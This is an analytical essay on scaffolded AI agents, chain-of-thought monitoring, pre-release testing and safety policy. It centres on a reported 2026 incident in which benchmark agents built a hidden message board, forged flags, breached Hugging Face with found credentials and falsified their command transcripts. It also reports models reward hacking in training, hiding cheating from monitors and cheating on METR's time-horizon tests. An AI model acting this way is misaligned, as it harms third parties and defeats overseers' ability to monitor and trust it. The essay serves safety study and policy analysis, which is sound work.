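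By 2026, the critic's forecast about training had held up better. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools seems to have added much more than a marginal improvement, and the small differences between coding scaffolds suggest that most of the planning happens in the trained model. But Christiano was right that agents would still write out their reasoning in words and use ordinary software. His hope about reward hacking failed most clearly, since OpenAI now says that all frontier language models do it.

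These changes also weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer to the worry that the model might have hidden goals. They argued that the model couldn't secretly steer the agent because it isn't told that its answers control one and has no information about how the scaffold works. A model trained together with its scaffold can learn both. Their stronger reply is that a model with fixed weights could pursue a plan across many sessions only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

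Cotton-Barratt had warned about this mixture, because an agent that gets its aims from training may have a reason to misrepresent them in its written thoughts. He recommended fine-tuning models to give honest, helpful answers, not to achieve large goals in the world. He was also wary of automated searches for whichever scaffold does best on a fixed set of tasks, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine works. Developers could limit such searches to scaffolds that people can understand, which he thought might even make the searching faster. But a readable scaffold wouldn't reveal aims that the model had acquired in training.

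### Can people trust the reasoning they read?

In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because the prompt had hinted at it, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't worried, because they thought agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reason is weak, since an agent's prompt fills up with its own earlier guesses, web pages and messages from other agents, and any of these can favour one answer.

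In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but the tests show that a model's long reasoning can still leave out what decided its answer.

However, a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, while a plan with dozens of steps is too much work for a single forward pass. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias. This advantage will shrink if models keep getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less useful for monitoring. That is consistent with the model doing more reasoning unwritten, although a change in how it writes could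 have the same effect.

Developers can also make the problem worse by accident. In another experiment from 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Developers who use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour therefore have a strong reason not to penalise a model in training for what it writes there.

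### Scaffolds that anyone can build

Scaffolded agents that are easy to read are safer only if someone wants to read them. Scaffolds cost little to build, so a person with access to a capable model can make one without any checks and keep no records. One supporter of these agents was frightened by the prospect of open-source versions, but thought the agents' safety advantages justified the risk.

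Christiano answered mainly that making the easy improvements to scaffolds early would avoid a jump in capabilities. If companies spent billions on models and only millions on scaffolds, someone could later make existing models far more capable at little cost. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better scaffolds would slow it by half a day later, when fewer easy improvements remained. He also doubted that secrecy would achieve much, because several people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release.

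This is a reasonable answer to the worry about sudden progress, but it doesn't help much with misuse. Criminals can use an improved scaffold whether or not it was easy to invent. Making them leave readable records would require control over the model itself, which a developer keeps when it sells access but loses when it publishes the weights.

### Agents on a message board

The July 2026 attack is a test of these arguments for agents with readable reasoning and a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most or all of the others used Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent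 of the models' abilities.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but all of them could download software packages from the same internal server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task set up the main message board there on 8 July, leaving messages for others in folder names. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

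Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to explore their surroundings and find the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. METR believes they could have passed by submitting these flags. But the agents had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They therefore put most of their effort into making it look as if they had, although OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

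Some of them looked for clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The attacking agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

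### What the records revealed

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought. From the attack logs alone, they might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers. The chains of thought suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident their own tasks were impossible.

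The agents' organisation was also visible in the records. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers.

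This supports the objection that parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, even with a lot of time. Someone who read only one transcript might have seen an agent asking a stranger for help and missed that hundreds of other agents were working on the same plan.

Still, many of the individual steps were plainly dangerous. OpenAI later tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run, on a sample of the transcripts. In preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested a similar check in 2023, with GPT-4 grading each plan for danger. Such a check could have stopped much of this attack, but it might miss a plan in which every step looks harmless.

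The agents also learned to falsify the record of what they did, so that a transcript showed one command while another ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests, and the agents had to set up the trick with commands visible in the transcript. However, METR couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chain of thought, although it described their deceptions openly. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about what their reasoning revealed because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, that policy preserved some of the best evidence of the deception. The written reasoning may still have been incomplete, and investigators can't see a motive that an agent never wrote down.

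Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the team left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear.

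People misread the records too. METR's team first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit that PHASEONE was an agent's name. Stephen Fowler had warned in *Scaffolded LLMs* that clear-looking language may be hard to interpret correctly, even before anything pushes an agent to obscure its meaning.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so they paraphrased others. METR says the published report discloses every important redaction. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive and argued that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents. Another wanted to know the name of an agent that had recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join.

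### Why nobody stopped the attack in time

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving one another notes during training in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were accessing the internet without permission.

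On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand why the message board mattered, and the agents built a new one the next day.

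OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought, but mainly those of coding agents its staff used, and much less those from research runs. When it later searched the reasoning from the research model's training, it found that cheating had increased over time. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took full control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded.

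Training had selected these habits, as Cotton-Barratt feared, without anyone writing them into a scaffold. The agents' reasoning was still readable enough for OpenAI to find them afterwards. If the company had searched that reasoning during training, it might have fixed the faulty tasks before the model learned so much from them.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its searches after learning what this attack looked like, so a different attack would be a fairer test.

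More monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 30,000 harmless runs and raises a serious alert in 1% of them. Staff would have 300 false alarms to investigate, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each. Under OpenAI's new rules, they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Frequent pauses would pressure them to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss alerts more quickly. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the message board but still let the run continue.

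## Can tests before release cover what a scaffolded agent will later do?

Tests before release can show what a model does in the scaffolds that testers tried, but they can't cover every later scaffold or the memory an agent builds up in use. Even a model's current abilities can be hard to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The EU's code of practice and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI all provide for some review after release, but none has a specific rule for memory.

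### What a low score can hide

A test score depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget and how hard the testers try to elicit the ability, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. One success proves that an agent can do something dangerous, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Users also make far more attempts than testers. Suppose one in 10,000 possible scaffolds would let a model write a working computer worm. Testers who try 200 scaffolds at random have a 2% chance of finding one. If users later try 100,000, they will almost certainly find one.

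Testers can make up for this by giving themselves advantages that users won't have, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune it. They can also put more work into improving the scaffold. METR (2024) recommends doing this on one set of tasks and then measuring the model on another. The first set shows which failures are easy to fix. For example, if an agent fails because it writes commands in the wrong format, a clearer prompt may be enough. The second set keeps testers from tailoring the scaffold to the tasks used to measure the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, publishes its testing software, Inspect, so anyone can run the same tasks with different scaffolds and tools.

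Evaluators can also add a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous somewhat before it reaches the dangerous level in a test. METR (2024) gives two reasons for this. The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights.

Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set it at six times the effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If the gains from two such techniques multiply, they total more than 25-fold, far more than a sixfold buffer covers. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the number in 2024, along with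 a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. It thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to set a precise size for the buffer.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes when elicitation can put an upper limit on risk. A developer replaces the people it doesn't trust with a test team that is at least as dangerous, and sees how much harm the team could do. This works for a fixed product with known users, but not for a model with public weights, because no team can stand in for every researcher who might find a better scaffold over the following years. Redwood Research proposes forecasting such improvements and continuing to test whether they have arrived.

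### Three time horizons for one model

More elicitation effort normally gives a more accurate score, but not when a model uses its extra skill to exploit the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tried to measure its time horizon.

OpenAI gave METR (2026) unusually good access: the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code showing the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold.

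| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By dropping those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

Scoring can matter this much because cheating may make up a large share of a model's runs. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task eight times, solves it honestly twice, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs and 75% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the task beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly at it and within it, respectively.

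All three methods are flawed. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the work honestly but took a shortcut. Dropping the runs with cheating probably overrates the model, because a model is likely to cheat most when honest work is going badly. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but that figure still has some value for someone worried about hacking, since finding a hidden test suite takes some of the same skills.

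Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as honest success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is about 24 times as large, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The choice of scoring rule therefore shifted the measured horizon more than most new models do.

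METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That conclusion is probably correct, but an independent test is supposed to check the developer's results and show whether the trend has broken, and METR had to rely on both.

METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the task wording can affect how much a model cheats. Two careful teams could therefore get different horizons from the same model on the same tasks. Stricter instructions might reduce cheating, but the test would then measure how the model behaves under instructions that its users may never give it.

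METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as seeking power. It credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its policy of not training against the chain of thought. About two weeks later, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, during a type of research run that OpenAI monitored less closely.

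A model that cheated less would not necessarily be safer. METR warns that it might only have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly cautions that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

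### When testing no longer comes last

Developers have usually trained a model, tested it and then released the same weights, so the test results described the model people went on to use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage" for safety work and argues that agents that keep learning will end it.

An agent that has worked in a company's purchasing department for six months might have notes about suppliers, earlier mistakes and its managers' preferences. No tester would have seen it in that state. Testers could invent six months of notes before release, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that these would be realistic. A working agent keeps some notes and discards others, and the notes it keeps affect what it later does, experiences and writes down. Testers may be able to create a memory of the right size but not reproduce this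 long process of selection.

The missing history matters mainly because testers don't know what to write in the agent's notes. If the weights are fixed and the memory is text, the agent's behaviour depends on what the notes contain, not how they got there. A tester with exact copies of the model, scaffold, notes and working files could therefore test the real agent without inventing notes. But customers would have to share confidential notes, and the method can't help before release, when the notes don't exist yet. If the agent also changes its weights, the tester needs a copy of those too.

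Safeguards from training can lose their effect in the same way. A developer might remove dangerous biology from a model's training text, but an agent that keeps learning could learn it while doing tasks. A malicious user could also feed it the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. This is harder to catch than an attack through a fine-tuning service, where filters can inspect the whole dataset at once. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can at least check that text.

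### Testing again after release

Developers could repeat their tests while people are using the agents. This would take much more work than one round before release, because agents that began as identical copies become different from one another. If 1% of them have picked up a dangerous habit, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the habit affects one agent in 10,000, the sample has to include about 30,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the test always reveals the habit. Mallen adds that the people who could run these tests may already be busy with the next model.

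To narrow the search, he suggests using software to look for notes that agents consult unusually often, or that change their behaviour in a worrying way. Developers could also ask an agent whether its memory contains signs of harmful values, though an agent that has come to share those values might not report them.

Limits on learning would make the original tests more useful. If a company restores its agents to their tested state every week, testers only need to cover what an agent can learn in a week, and they can produce a week of realistic experience before release. But the agent never learns anything that takes longer than that. The essay on continual learning describes another option, in which a developer lets an agent learn without limit inside the company and regularly releases a tested snapshot. Customers would get a fixed agent that has learned a great deal, but the untested version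 would be at work inside the AI company, where it could do serious damage.

Outside reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, assessed the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July but was published on 5 November. That gap of sixteen weeks was about as long as time horizons were taking to double. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

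Continuous monitoring avoids this delay and covers the agent in its current state, including all its memories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use with tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release. But a monitor can only catch a harmful action once the agent starts planning or attempting it, whereas a test can provoke the action where it does no damage.

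### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic's policy, last updated in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the companies' own rules.

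| | European Commission | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds in tests | Must match the expected use and what people misusing the model could build | No specific rule | Best scaffolds available at the time |
| Improvement after the tests | Safety margin | Each report includes plans for monitoring risks | Treats one round of elicitation as a minimum, not a ceiling |
| When the developer must look again | When abilities or use change materially, and usually every six months for its most capable models | Every three to six months, and when a new model is significantly more capable | When a significant change in deployment makes the earlier assessment inapplicable |
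| Memory built up in use | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The EU code is the most detailed about elicitation. Its example measures, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), include fine-tuning and changing the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget. OpenAI also judges models together with their tools in practice. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

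An agent's growing memory could count as a material change under the EU code, or as a significant one under OpenAI's framework. But both rules work best when the developer makes a single decision, such as giving a model a new tool. If thousands of agents each write a few notes a day, no single note looks like a significant change, and the developer may not be able to read notes that its customers store themselves.

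Anthropic's fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but it can be slow. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. A change just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, but it isn't clear that an old model with a better scaffold would qualify. The company's 2024 policy was more explicit, requiring a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

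Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. In 2025, when Mallen wrote about values spreading through shared memory, he knew of no leading AI company whose safety policy addressed the problem. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 still doesn't mention it.
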